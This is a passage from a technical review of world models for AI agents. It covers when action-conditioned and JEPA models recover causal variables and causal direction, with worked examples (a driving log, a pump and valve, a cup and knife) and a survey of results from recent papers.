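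The predictability of a purely nonlinear feature of the state is at most λ_max². A positive margin γ therefore guarantees that the encoder does better by keeping a true direction of the state than by replacing it with a nonlinear feature. With shares of 0.9 and 0.85, the margin is 0.85 − 0.9² = 0.04. With shares of 0.9 and 0.7, it is 0.7 − 0.9² = −0.11 and the guarantee no longer applies, although in simulations the errors changed smoothly as γ crossed zero.

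If both margins are positive, every model that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection, and correctly predicts the mean next state for every action, however rare. (A rotation can mix the original variables together, so recovering them individually is a further problem.)

Real training stops short of the lowest possible loss, however, and then a small ρ matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any δ, some predictor has an excess error of exactly δ on the log and an error of δ/ρ on actions that vary around the policy's usual choice with variance 1. The model with no action effect is one example. With ρ = 0.01, its excess error on the log is 0.0025, and its mean squared error on the more varied actions is 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training will produce them. In simulations with no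 action noise, though, the trained models were accurate on logged actions and badly wrong on others. Planning improved as the noise increased.

Zhang and colleagues call δ/ρ a "counterfactual" error, but in this report's terms it is interventional, because it concerns the average result of other actions. The theorem rules out the unseen hazard by assuming that the observations reveal the whole state and that the noise is independent of the action. Anyone who cites the theorem to support a claim about a real robot has to defend both assumptions, as well as the assumption of linear dynamics.

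### How a JEPA can leave its action input unused

A JEPA learns the representation that it predicts. If the encoder drops whatever the action changes, the predictor can make its predictions without using the action. It can also do this if past observations already predict the action, as in the linear example.

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, measured how much a predictor uses the action in a small simulated system. Their predictor has one component for changes that don't depend on the action and another that is multiplied by the action. After ordinary training, the action component was about 0.03 times the size of the other. They explain that the target encoder has seen the actual future, so the target already contains the action's effect and the predictor can match it without using the action input. This can't be the whole explanation, because knowing an unpredictable action would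 still help the predictor unless the representation had lost the action's effect.

To remedy this, they drew fresh random actions, ran the simulator from the current state and trained on the results. They call these results counterfactual targets, though the targets are again interventional. The ratio rose from 0.03 to about 1. But a recurrent network of similar size, trained the same way, gave the same answer to all 500 test questions whatever actions it received. The method also requires a simulator, so it does not work for recorded videos.

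### Action codes inferred from video

Most video comes with no record of actions. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Genie* that a model trained on such video can still be made playable. They used 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. An encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame and summarises the change as one of eight codes. A decoder learns to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. With so few codes, each has to stand for a common kind of change. After training, a player picks the codes instead of the encoder. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning across different scenes, so learning to use them was like learning the buttons on a new controller.

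Their controllability score compares video generated from inferred codes with video generated from random ones. A large gap shows that the codes affect the video, but not that they represent actions. The encoder has seen the next frame, so a code that recorded drifting clouds would also reconstruct that frame better than a random code would. This may matter little in platform games, where the player causes much of what changes on screen.

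In most other video, much of the change has nothing to do with the agent. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear version of the method amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, when changes are uncorrelated with the current frame. The codes therefore capture the largest changes, whatever caused them. They capture the agent's actions better when behaviour in the data is more random, or when they are also trained to predict real actions where labels exist.

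Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved a stronger result for a similar linear model. If the scenery varies in every direction of the observation, every code that minimises the reconstruction error contains information about the next frame's scenery. They also tested a trained nonlinear model using robot videos and copies in which a simulated robot replaces the original and performs the same action. They inferred a code from a current frame showing the original robot and a next frame showing the substitute, then gave the decoder the current frame and this code. If the code held only the action, the output would show the original robot after moving. Instead, the output resembled the frame with the substitute, so the code had carried over the substitute's appearance.

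In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in robot control using DreamDojo, a world model that learns from codes inferred from human video before it adapts to real robot commands. When the command was zero, the robot in the generated video kept moving. When they gave the model commands from another video, the generated robot failed to reproduce that video's motion.

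Their method, CD-LAM, changes how the codes are learned in three ways. It gives the robot and the objects it handles more weight than the background, groups the codes of similar actions together, and pushes the code for two identical frames towards zero. They measured errors as the distance in pixels between how the foreground moved and how it should have moved:

| DreamDojo size | Test | Before | After |
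|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Zero command | 10.71 | 5.03 |
| 2 billion parameters | Commands from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 |
| 14 billion parameters | Zero command | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| 14 billion parameters | Commands from another video | 24.82 | 21.11 |

The improvement under zero commands is large, but CD-LAM is trained on nearly the same task, since it pushes the code for identical frames towards zero. The transferred commands better test whether the model follows actions in general, and there the error fell by only 7% and 15%. Image quality is not a substitute for such tests, because pixel-level similarity to the real video explained only 14% of the variation in motion error across generated videos.

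An encoder computes the code from the next frame, so even a perfectly clean code summarises an outcome rather than what an agent did. Until someone specifies which physical command corresponds to each code, claims about the effects of the model's "actions" have no definite meaning in the world.

### What the usual checks miss

Two common checks alter the action input and test whether predictions of the logged outcomes get worse. One replaces every action with zero, and the other shuffles the actions among the cases. A third check takes new actions at random and compares their results with the model's predictions. The table shows the mean squared errors from all three checks on the linear example, for the true equation, the model with no action effect, and a model that reverses the action's effect, z′ = −0.1z − 0.5a. Here z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the new actions vary around the policy's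 usual choice with variance 1.

| Model | Logged actions | Zeroed | Shuffled | New random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.505 | 0 |
| No action effect | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Reversed effect | 0.01 | 0.2525 | 0.505 | 1 |

Zeroing and shuffling both detect the model that ignores its action input. Neither test distinguishes the true equation from the reversed one, because both check only whether the model uses the action, not whether it predicts the action's effect correctly. A model fitted to the confounded driving log would also pass. Shuffling the braking records would raise its squared error by about 9%, even though the model gets the direction of braking's effect wrong.

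Shuffling the actions is usually a cleaner test than zeroing them. In tests of *LiteNWM* (2026), a world model for robot navigation, shuffling changed the path the system chose in 64% of cases. Zeroing raised the error slightly more, but *LiteNWM* treats it as secondary because zeros also change the distribution of inputs, so a poor result might reflect unfamiliar inputs more than reliance on the action. Zeroing can also have little effect on a model that does use its actions. When Radha and Goktas asked their retrained model about the direction of a hidden velocity, it was right 77% of the time with the correct actions, 73% with none, 69% with shuffled actions and 64% with wrong ones. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 53%.

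Zeroing the command is more informative when the correct outcome is known in advance. Wei and colleagues knew that a robot given a zero command should stay still, so they could tell whether a prediction was wrong, not just whether it had changed. But their test covers only one action, so a model could pass it and still mispredict the effect of every command that moves the robot.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) describes a fault that none of these checks would reveal. A model trained on robot commands in one notation was given the same movements in another. Its success at choosing the action that reached a goal fell from 53% to 15%, although each notation could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other. The model had learned what follows certain numbers, and this transferred poorly when the same movements were written with different numbers.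 A claim about such a model should therefore specify the notation.

Of the three checks, only trying new random actions directly tests the own-action standard. Randomising removes any link between the action and hidden causes, and it supplies actions that the log lacks. In the driving example, deciding when to brake by coin toss would reveal the true rates of 4.8% and 16.8%, but it would be unsafe on a public road.

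Such a test still has limits that matter for benchmark design. Random movements rarely produce skilled actions. A robot arm moving at random will almost never pick up a cup, so the test may miss the contact with objects that caused the largest errors in *AnyGoal*. The correct answer also depends on the setting, because it averages over hidden causes whose frequency can vary. On a test track where the hazard was present half the time, constant braking would lead to collisions at 10.5% of moments instead of 4.8%, so a model that was right about the road would appear to be wrong.

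## Does the model know which part of the world affects which?

An action-conditioned model that gives the exact probability of every next state after every action, however rare, fully meets the own-action standard. But it may not determine which parts of the state affect which others. In that case, it can't predict what happens when someone other than the agent changes one of those parts.

### One kernel, several directions

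Suppose an industrial plant has a pump and a valve, and their states are logged once a minute. X is 1 if the pump is running and 0 if it is stopped. Y is 1 if the valve is open and 0 if it is shut. Each variable is 1 half the time, the two agree 90% of the time, and each minute's state is independent of the previous one. For now, the agent's only action is to wait. The transition kernel therefore consists of four probabilities: 0.45 for running and open, 0.45 for stopped and shut, 0.05 for running and shut, and 0.05 for stopped and open.

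Perhaps the pump starts at random and the valve follows it 90% of the time. Perhaps the valve opens at random and the pump follows. The product 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 comes out the same whichever variable goes first. Or perhaps neither affects the other, and a hidden controller picks 1 or 0 at random, with a pump that always obeys and a valve that obeys 90% of the time. These accounts disagree only when somebody forces one of the variables:

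| Account | Valve open, after forcing the pump on | Pump running, after forcing the valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Pump affects valve | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Valve affects pump | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden controller | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network that has learned the kernel perfectly has learned nothing that picks out a row.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. Its main theorem recovers a transition function from a capable agent's choices, and the paper examines how much causal knowledge comes with that function, using a state made of two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y. An agent that plans with the transition function alone can be optimal at every goal in that environment, yet almost every transition function is consistent both with X affecting Y and with Y affecting X. The agent can therefore be optimal at new tasks without knowing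 the direction. It needs to know the direction only when the environment itself changes, for example when the valve jams open and the agent has to predict whether the pump will run.

The argument covers only variables that change within the same time step. If the valve responds a minute late, the kernel contains P(Y′ = 1 | X = 1, Y) and P(Y′ = 1 | X = 0, Y). Any difference between them is an effect of the pump, provided the recorded state leaves out nothing relevant. Richens and colleagues grant that the transition function carries "a degree of causal information" but leave open how much of it a capable agent needs.

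Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, make a similar distinction when they list what data can determine about each component of a causal world model. With varied actions and no confounding, the action-conditioned transition can be interpreted causally. Passive data determine the graph among the state variables only up to Markov equivalence, so they show which variables are directly linked but only the direction of some links. A third variable can help establish direction. Suppose the water level in a tank is unrelated to the pump, but both correlate with the valve. If there are no hidden variables, both arrows must point at the valve, because any other arrangement would make the water level and the pump correlate. Passive data can't establish direction in this way for two linked variables on their own, or for three that are all directly linked. Kori and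 Russo warn that graphs in the same equivalence class can imply different effects for the same action.

### What a second action adds

Now the agent has a button that raises the pump's chance of running from 0.5 to 0.8. The valve still follows the pump 90% of the time, so after a press it is open with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When the valve is open, the pump is running with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97%.

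| Description | Quantity | Waiting | Pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump affects valve | Pump runs | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| | Valve open, if pump runs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Valve open, if pump is stopped | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Valve affects pump | Valve open | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| | Pump runs, if valve is open | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| | Pump runs, if valve is shut | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Both descriptions still fit the data perfectly, so the larger kernel doesn't identify the direction either. But if the pump affects the valve, the button changes one mechanism, whereas if the valve affects the pump, the button has to change both how often the valve opens and how the pump responds to it. This favours the pump as the cause only if we assume that an action disturbs few mechanisms, an assumption usually called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

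*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, for two variables, assuming that few mechanisms change between settings is enough to identify which variable affects the other. If X affects Y, then a change in either true mechanism, P(X) or P(Y | X), changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y). So if exactly one true mechanism has changed, the correct direction is the one that shows a single change. The proof allows equations of any form, but requires that effects never cancel exactly and that no hidden common cause varies within a setting.

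*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) illustrates why we might expect an action to change only one mechanism. A child places a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed lower down. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how position determines speed. Moving the light barriers does the opposite. Someone who wanted to change the distribution of speeds but keep the reverse relation, P(position | speed), would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and tune one change to match the other.

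That is a reason to find the assumption plausible, and some methods build it in. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a prior under which each mechanism has only a small chance of changing between settings. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) treats an agent's actions as interventions with unknown targets and assumes that each affects few variables. If such a method finds that few mechanisms changed, that finding is partly a result of the assumption.

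Another version of the idea uses learning speed. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), two models learn the relationship between A and B, variables with ten possible values each. One model treats A as the cause, and the other treats B as the cause. The experiment then changes P(A), keeps P(B | A) fixed and retrains both models. The model with the correct direction, A to B, adapts faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples, although both end up equally accurate. Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, confirm that the correct model has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause. When it is on the effect, they find cases in which the reversed model adapts faster. Speed is therefore a poor substitute for counting the mechanisms that changed, since Perry and colleagues'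 result holds whichever of the two mechanisms the intervention alters.

### When the few-mechanisms assumption fails

Suppose the button starts a cleaning cycle that changes both how often the pump runs and how the valve responds to it. Both descriptions then normally need two changes, so we can't use the rule to choose between them, which is a fairly harmless failure. Two changes would lead us to the wrong description only if the valve drove the pump and the button shifted the three lower probabilities in the table to exactly 0.74, 0.97 and 0.31. That would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but it is less remarkable in a control system, because engineers deliberately tune its parts to one another.

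A hidden common cause is more dangerous, because the rule can then give a confident wrong answer even though only one mechanism has changed. In the hidden controller example, suppose the button raises the chance that the controller picks 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The pump still always follows the controller, and the valve still follows it 90% of the time. Every number in the table comes out the same, so the rule gives the answer that the pump affects the valve, even though forcing the pump on would not change the valve.

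Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an everyday form of this problem. A precise instrument's reading is a near-perfect copy of the quantity it measures. If the copy is exact, no algorithm can tell from passive observation which of the two is the cause. Only an action that separates them, such as pressing on a barometer's needle, can show this. World models learn from sensor readings, so if X is really the pump's indicator lamp, the data could support "X affects Y" even though a robot that switched on the lamp would not change Y.

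### Ways to settle the direction

The most direct remedy is to force the variable itself. In this example, forcing the pump to start 20 times would be enough. The valve would be open on about 18 of those starts if the pump drives it, and on about 10 if it doesn't. A cut-off at 15 would give the wrong answer about 2% of the time or less. Forcing the valve as well would distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

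The experimenter still has to know that the forcing acts only on the pump. With an electrical device, they can check by opening the box and following the wires. If the box can't be opened, defining an intervention is circular again. Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose avoiding this circularity by starting from a list of elementary actions. They define X as a cause of Y if every action on the list changes exactly one of P(X) and P(Y | X). This makes the few-mechanisms assumption part of the definition of "cause" rather than a hypothesis about the world.

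The definition has odd consequences, which they acknowledge. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and a player can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can also add or remove a red ball. Swaps keep the total fixed, so they preserve the relation between the two counts. Adding or removing a red ball changes that relation but not the number of blue balls. Under this definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If we read the swap as a chemical reaction that turns red molecules into blue, the amount of product causes the amount of raw material.

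The causal direction between coarse variables may be undefined until someone specifies the possible actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia construct an example with averages that also applies to the plant. Suppose the plant has two units. The pump drives the valve in the first and the valve drives the pump in the second, but the log records only average pump activity and average valve opening. An operator who can reach only the first unit will correctly conclude that pumps drive valves, and an operator who can reach only the second will correctly conclude the reverse. Anyone who claims that a model has learned the right direction between variables such as "traffic" and "congestion" therefore needs to specify which actions they mean.

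Finer time resolution can help without any new intervention. If the valve opens two seconds after the pump starts, a log kept every second records the two events in different steps, and the kernel can then reveal the direction. But the model's input has to include enough past steps to cover the delay. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested a simulated door that opened three steps after an agent worked its switch. Their method found about 60% of the true links when the history covered at least three steps, and none when it was shorter. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in a delay, so a faster camera could make links harder to find if the model still sees only the same number of past steps.

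Some relations stay simultaneous however finely time is divided. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which always add up to 24. A person can't spend more time on one without spending less on another, so it makes little sense to ask which change caused the other. The joint angles and hinge positions of a mechanical linkage constrain each other in the same way, and robots contain many such linkages.

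The remaining option is to compare settings, such as several plants or the same plant in different seasons, and look for the description that changes least. Perry and colleagues trace this idea to Simon's invariance criterion, by which the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right kind of intervention. A later method, invariant causal prediction, finds the direct causes of one chosen variable by assuming that its mechanism is the same in every setting. We can't simply run it on every variable in turn, because that would assume every mechanism stays the same, leaving no changes to learn from.

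Perry and colleagues instead count, for each candidate graph, how many of its conditional distributions change between each pair of settings, and add up the counts. The true graph always has the lowest total. If there are enough settings and they differ in only a few mechanisms, it is very likely to be the only graph with that total. The settings have to be compared in pairs because pooling them can hide the causal direction. If the pump's schedule differs between plants A and B, and the valve's response differs between B and C, then both mechanisms vary in the pooled data and the direction can't be identified, although either pair would have revealed it. The hidden controller would make this method give a wrong answer too, for the same reason as before.

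### Does an explicit graph help?

If direction is hard to recover from a kernel, giving the model a causal graph might help. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks in which several agents have to coordinate: opening two doors in order, navigating without collisions, and passing one another in a narrow corridor. They replaced a share of the expert agents' actions with random ones, varying the share from almost none to almost all. A causal discovery algorithm for time series then estimated a graph of which variables affect which, and the main model used this graph to weight its inputs. A comparison model had the same data but no graph.

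Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. The share of random actions in the demonstrations confounded this correlation, because more randomness improved both the graph and the predictions. When Ghosh and colleagues held that share fixed, the correlation disappeared. When the models could observe the full state, the model without a graph predicted as well as the one with a graph. Collecting more demonstrations at the same level of randomness made little difference to either the graph or the predictions.

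Their assumptions largely explain this. They assume that every physical effect takes at least one time step, and they remove all same-step links from the graph. Under full observation, a well-learned kernel already contains the direction of every delayed effect, so the only benefit a correct graph might add is needing less data. The experiments do not address the pump-and-valve problem, because they contain no same-step effects and mostly test changes in how agents behave, not forced changes to single variables.

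The graph did help where information was missing. With a partial view, few training positions and a stretched version of the two-door layout, it cut the error by about half in positions the model had seen and by about a sixth in new ones. A deliberately corrupted graph was worse than no graph, and the damage grew with the share of random actions in the training data. So an explicit graph can make a model worse, and including one in the architecture is no evidence that it is the right graph.

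*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) reports larger gains in a different setting. Its agents are language models that work through separate services, such as payment and shipment in an online shop. An agent may often see a shipment follow a payment update and still mispredict what happens when the agent changes the payment. The proposed method, CausalCompose, logs each service's actions and events, looks for matching responses in the other services, and builds a graph from the links that pass checks on direction and delay. It then uses the graph to predict the results of a proposed action, and can send the action back for revision if a prerequisite is missing.

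The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and in two customer-service domains. The sequence model predicts from past trajectories and doesn't use a graph.

| Agent | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
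| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose scores higher in all three domains than agents that were given the true graph, so knowledge of the graph can't be the whole reason it does best. On airline tasks, the agents with the true graph also scored lower than the sequence model. Some of these differences may be noise. Many of the customer-service scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which would fit test sets of only 21 tasks, and Song and Cai advise against reading the results as precise rankings.

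The links also rest on weaker evidence than a forced intervention would provide. Song and Cai treat each action that an agent takes as "intervention-like", but a language model chooses its actions in response to circumstances, so their apparent effects may be confounded. Their formal rule keeps a link after a single successful check. They prove that this rule seldom misses a true link. For example, with ten links and a one-in-four chance of confirming each on any trial, the chance of missing any of them after 20 trials is at most 7%. The theorem does not limit the chance of keeping a false link, although the method recovered the graph without error in one test on 140 traces.

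In a further experiment, Song and Cai made the agent's current goal more prominent in its instructions without changing the causal graph. Success rose from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for agents with a discovered one. These gains from rewording are larger than most of the differences between world models in the table. Task success is weak evidence about whether an agent's model has the directions right, because an agent can have the right graph and fail to use it, or succeed for reasons unrelated to it.

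## When a model trained on images recovers the causal variables

The plant's log listed the pump and the valve in separate columns, so the question was which one affects the other. A camera pointed at the same plant records only pixels. We can use a model trained on its video to answer questions about the pump only if something in the model corresponds to the pump, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that.

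### How a rotation hides the variables

Suppose a video shows a cup and a knife sliding independently along a table. Let s₁ be the cup's position and s₂ the knife's, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A network could encode each frame as s₁ and s₂, or it could use

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. It loses no information, because s₁ = (u + v)/√2 and s₂ = (u − v)/√2. It also preserves distances, so a model that predicts u and v has the same squared error as one that predicts s₁ and s₂. Like s₁ and s₂, u and v are independent and Gaussian with variance 1.

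The difference appears when someone sets one coordinate. If both objects start at 0, u and v are 0 too. Setting u to 1 while keeping v at 0 then moves both the cup and the knife by 0.71. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife.

A rotated model can still meet the own-action standard. Its predictions after each action are correct, and a planner that minimises distance to a goal will choose the same actions in either set of coordinates. Adding actions to the input is not enough to remove the rotation, which remains under the theorem by Zhang and colleagues. It is harder to justify the claim that the model can predict what would follow if somebody else moved the knife, because no single coordinate represents the knife.

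Causal variables are easier to recover with labels than without them. If the codes are an exact rotation of d variables, then d images with known and sufficiently different states determine the rotation. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator's true states as labels, and its theorem assumes that the labels fix every coordinate.

Researchers usually score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. They pair each true variable with a different learned coordinate, choosing the pairing with the highest average absolute correlation, and report that average. A perfect score is 1. The coordinates u and v score about 0.7, so an MCC of 0.7 can mean that two variables are completely mixed.

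### From impossibility to interventions

Without further assumptions, no method can recover the variables from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves this for arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains the idea behind the proof. Any set of variables that could have generated the images can be mixed into a second set that generates the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that separates the variables in one set must mix those in the other, and more images do not help to choose between the two sets.

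Causal representation learning tries to recover variables that people could in principle intervene on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that this typically requires observations gathered under several interventions on the hidden variables. These observations help because a wrong description usually needs more mechanisms to change than the right one does. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, in a linear setting with d variables, unlimited data from at least d environments determine the variables and their graph up to a specified ambiguity.

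These guarantees have not transferred easily to real equipment. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The experimenters controlled the true variables, which were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the two polariser angles. None of the methods recovered these variables consistently.

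One method was given 60,000 images from six conditions. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.891 on images from a simulator of the tunnel but only 0.285 on real ones. A network trained with labels could read all five settings from the real images, so those images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues suspect that noise in the real images lowered the score, because the method assumes that the variables determine each image exactly.

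### Recovery up to a rotation

Several theorems about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) appeared in 2026. One JEPA, called LeJEPA, trains an encoder to give consecutive frames similar codes while keeping the overall distribution of codes close to a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian requirement stops the encoder from giving every frame the same code.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with d independent standard Gaussian variables, each of which changes by

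sᵢ′ = r sᵢ + √(1 − r²) × noise

where r is between 0 and 1 and the noise is also standard Gaussian. Each frame is x = g(s) for some unknown function g. They prove that the loss is as low as possible exactly when the code equals Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

To see why, split a code into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The correlation between its values in consecutive frames is

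w₁r + w₂r² + w₃r³ + …

If r is 0.9, a linear code has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and a purely quadratic code has a correlation of 0.81. Training makes consecutive codes as similar as possible, so the best codes are entirely linear, and the Gaussian requirement then leaves only rotations and reflections. Zhang and colleagues' representation margin depends on the same comparison.

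This kind of training cannot remove the remaining rotation. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, no criterion based only on the distribution of the codes can detect the rotation. The theorem also assumes that each variable changes independently of the others, which means there are no causal relations between them. It therefore covers only the recovery of the state, not of which variable affects which.

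Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables give this guarantee of linear recovery. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.999.

They then used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the codes. Next they used frames from 10,000 episodes in which a goal-directed policy moved the arm. The arm and the rendering were the same, but now the angles explained at most 50%, whatever the gap between paired frames. With consecutive frames, a linear readout recovered the first joint fairly well (R² of 0.71) and the second not at all (−0.03).

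This is a warning for anyone who trains on logs of skilled behaviour, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once: the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits.

### Two ways to remove the rotation

Zheng and colleagues use the fact that different variables usually affect different parts of an image. Moving the cup changes one set of pixels and moving the knife changes another, while changing u or v changes both. They prove that if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities, and effects do not cancel, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers each variable up to order and sign.

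The method can be applied to an already trained network and needs no labels or actions. But it builds on LeJEPA's result, so it relies on the same Gaussian assumption. Its own condition can also fail in ordinary scenes. For example, if a ball can roll anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels. So far, the tests cover only simulated or rendered data.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use the agent's actions instead and do not require Gaussian variables. Their world has d variables that change by

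sᵢ′ = fᵢ(direct causes of sᵢ, a, εᵢ)

and each frame is again x = g(s). Their method, A-JEPA, learns codes z and a predictor p(z′ | z, a). The predictor treats the next codes as independent of one another once the current codes and the action are known. Training minimises

−E[log p(z′ | z, a)] − λH(z′)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the codes are, and λ is its weight.

The theorem assumes that every effect takes at least one time step and that the noise terms εᵢ are independent of one another, of the current state and of the action. The transition kernel is then a product with one factor per variable:

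p(s′ | s, a) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ′ | direct causes of sᵢ, a)

The function g must be smooth and invertible, so that a single frame determines the whole state. There must be exactly d codes, and training must reach the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

The crucial assumption is about the actions. Let qᵢ be the logarithm of the i-th factor, and let ∂qᵢ and ∂²qᵢ be its first and second derivatives with respect to sᵢ′. Each action then has a list of 2d numbers:

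w(a) = (∂q₁, …, ∂q_d, ∂²q₁, …, ∂²q_d)

At every state, there must be 2d + 1 actions, a₀ to a₂d, for which the 2d differences w(a₁) − w(a₀), …, w(a₂d) − w(a₀) are linearly independent. This means no difference is a weighted sum of the others, so the actions change the mechanisms in enough distinct ways.

If these conditions hold, then zᵢ = hᵢ(s_π(i)), where π is a reordering and each hᵢ is invertible. Each code therefore represents one true variable, though the codes may be in a different order and each may be on a different, possibly nonlinear, scale.

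### Why varied actions help

Suppose one action jolts the cup's end of the table. The cup's next position now has variance 4 around its predicted value, and the knife's has variance 1. A jolt to the cup shifts both u and v, so their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.6. A-JEPA's predictor treats the codes as independent and cannot represent this correlation, so u and v have a higher loss than s₁ and s₂.

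With only this action, a network could still mix the variables and keep its errors uncorrelated by halving s₁ before rotating. Under a second action, where both variances are 1, the same network's errors would be correlated.

The proof extends the idea to every smooth mixture. Write each true variable as a function of the codes, sᵢ = Tᵢ(z). For any two codes zⱼ and zₖ, the predictor's log probability has no term that involves both. Comparing an action with a₀ therefore gives

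Σᵢ [Δ∂qᵢ × ∂²Tᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ + Δ∂²qᵢ × (∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂Tᵢ/∂zₖ)] = 0

where Δ is the difference between the two actions. Each pair of codes has 2d unknowns, namely the terms that contain T, and the 2d comparisons supply 2d equations. If the differences in w are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. Then (∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂Tᵢ/∂zₖ) = 0, which means that no true variable depends on two codes. For u and v these products are ½ and −½, so the theorem rules them out.

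The requirement on actions is stronger than it sounds. If sᵢ′ is Gaussian with mean mᵢ and variance σᵢ², then

∂qᵢ = −(sᵢ′ − mᵢ)/σᵢ² and ∂²qᵢ = −1/σᵢ²

When the variables are Gaussian, the actions have to change both their means and their variances. If actions shift only the means, ∂²qᵢ never changes, so half the entries in every difference are zero. If they change only the variances, ∂qᵢ is a fixed multiple of ∂²qᵢ at any given state. In either case, at most d of the differences can be independent. A motor command that moves a joint with the same precision every time changes only the mean.

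The theorem is stated for weights λ > 1, and its proof requires the loss to reach a lower bound. When λ > 1, the loss can reach that bound only if the codes are uniformly distributed and independent of one another. The true variables would then also have to be independent at any one moment, which is rare when variables affect each other over time. Setting λ = 1 removes this requirement, and the rest of the proof still works. In the simulations, recovery was poor at weights corresponding roughly to λ > 1 and best at about 0.96, although the training loss only approximates the entropy term.

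### What A-JEPA recovered

For a simulated world with five variables, the theorem requires 11 actions. Recovery improved gradually, with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rising from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with 50. With plenty of action settings, MCC stayed at about 0.90 to 0.96 for worlds with five to ten variables.

Liu and colleagues then broke the assumptions one at a time. When they removed parts of the observations, so that a frame no longer determined the state, MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531. Recovery also got worse when actions changed only the means or only the variances. Replacing the Gaussian noise with either of two heavier-tailed kinds hurt recovery only slightly, while uniform noise hurt it more.

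Recovering the links between variables was harder than recovering the variables. When MCC was about 0.96, the best F1 score for the links was about 0.70. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. Most of the errors were missed links.

In four visual control tasks, A-JEPA had a higher MCC than two existing JEPA models, LeWM and PLDM. A task in which a robot arm moves a cube shows most clearly that a model's codes can contain information about the state without separating its variables. A nonlinear decoder recovered the true state from PLDM's codes with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. In the runs that Liu and colleagues used to choose the number of codes, A-JEPA scored 0.926 on Reacher, 0.865 on the cube task and 0.620 on pushing a T-shaped block.

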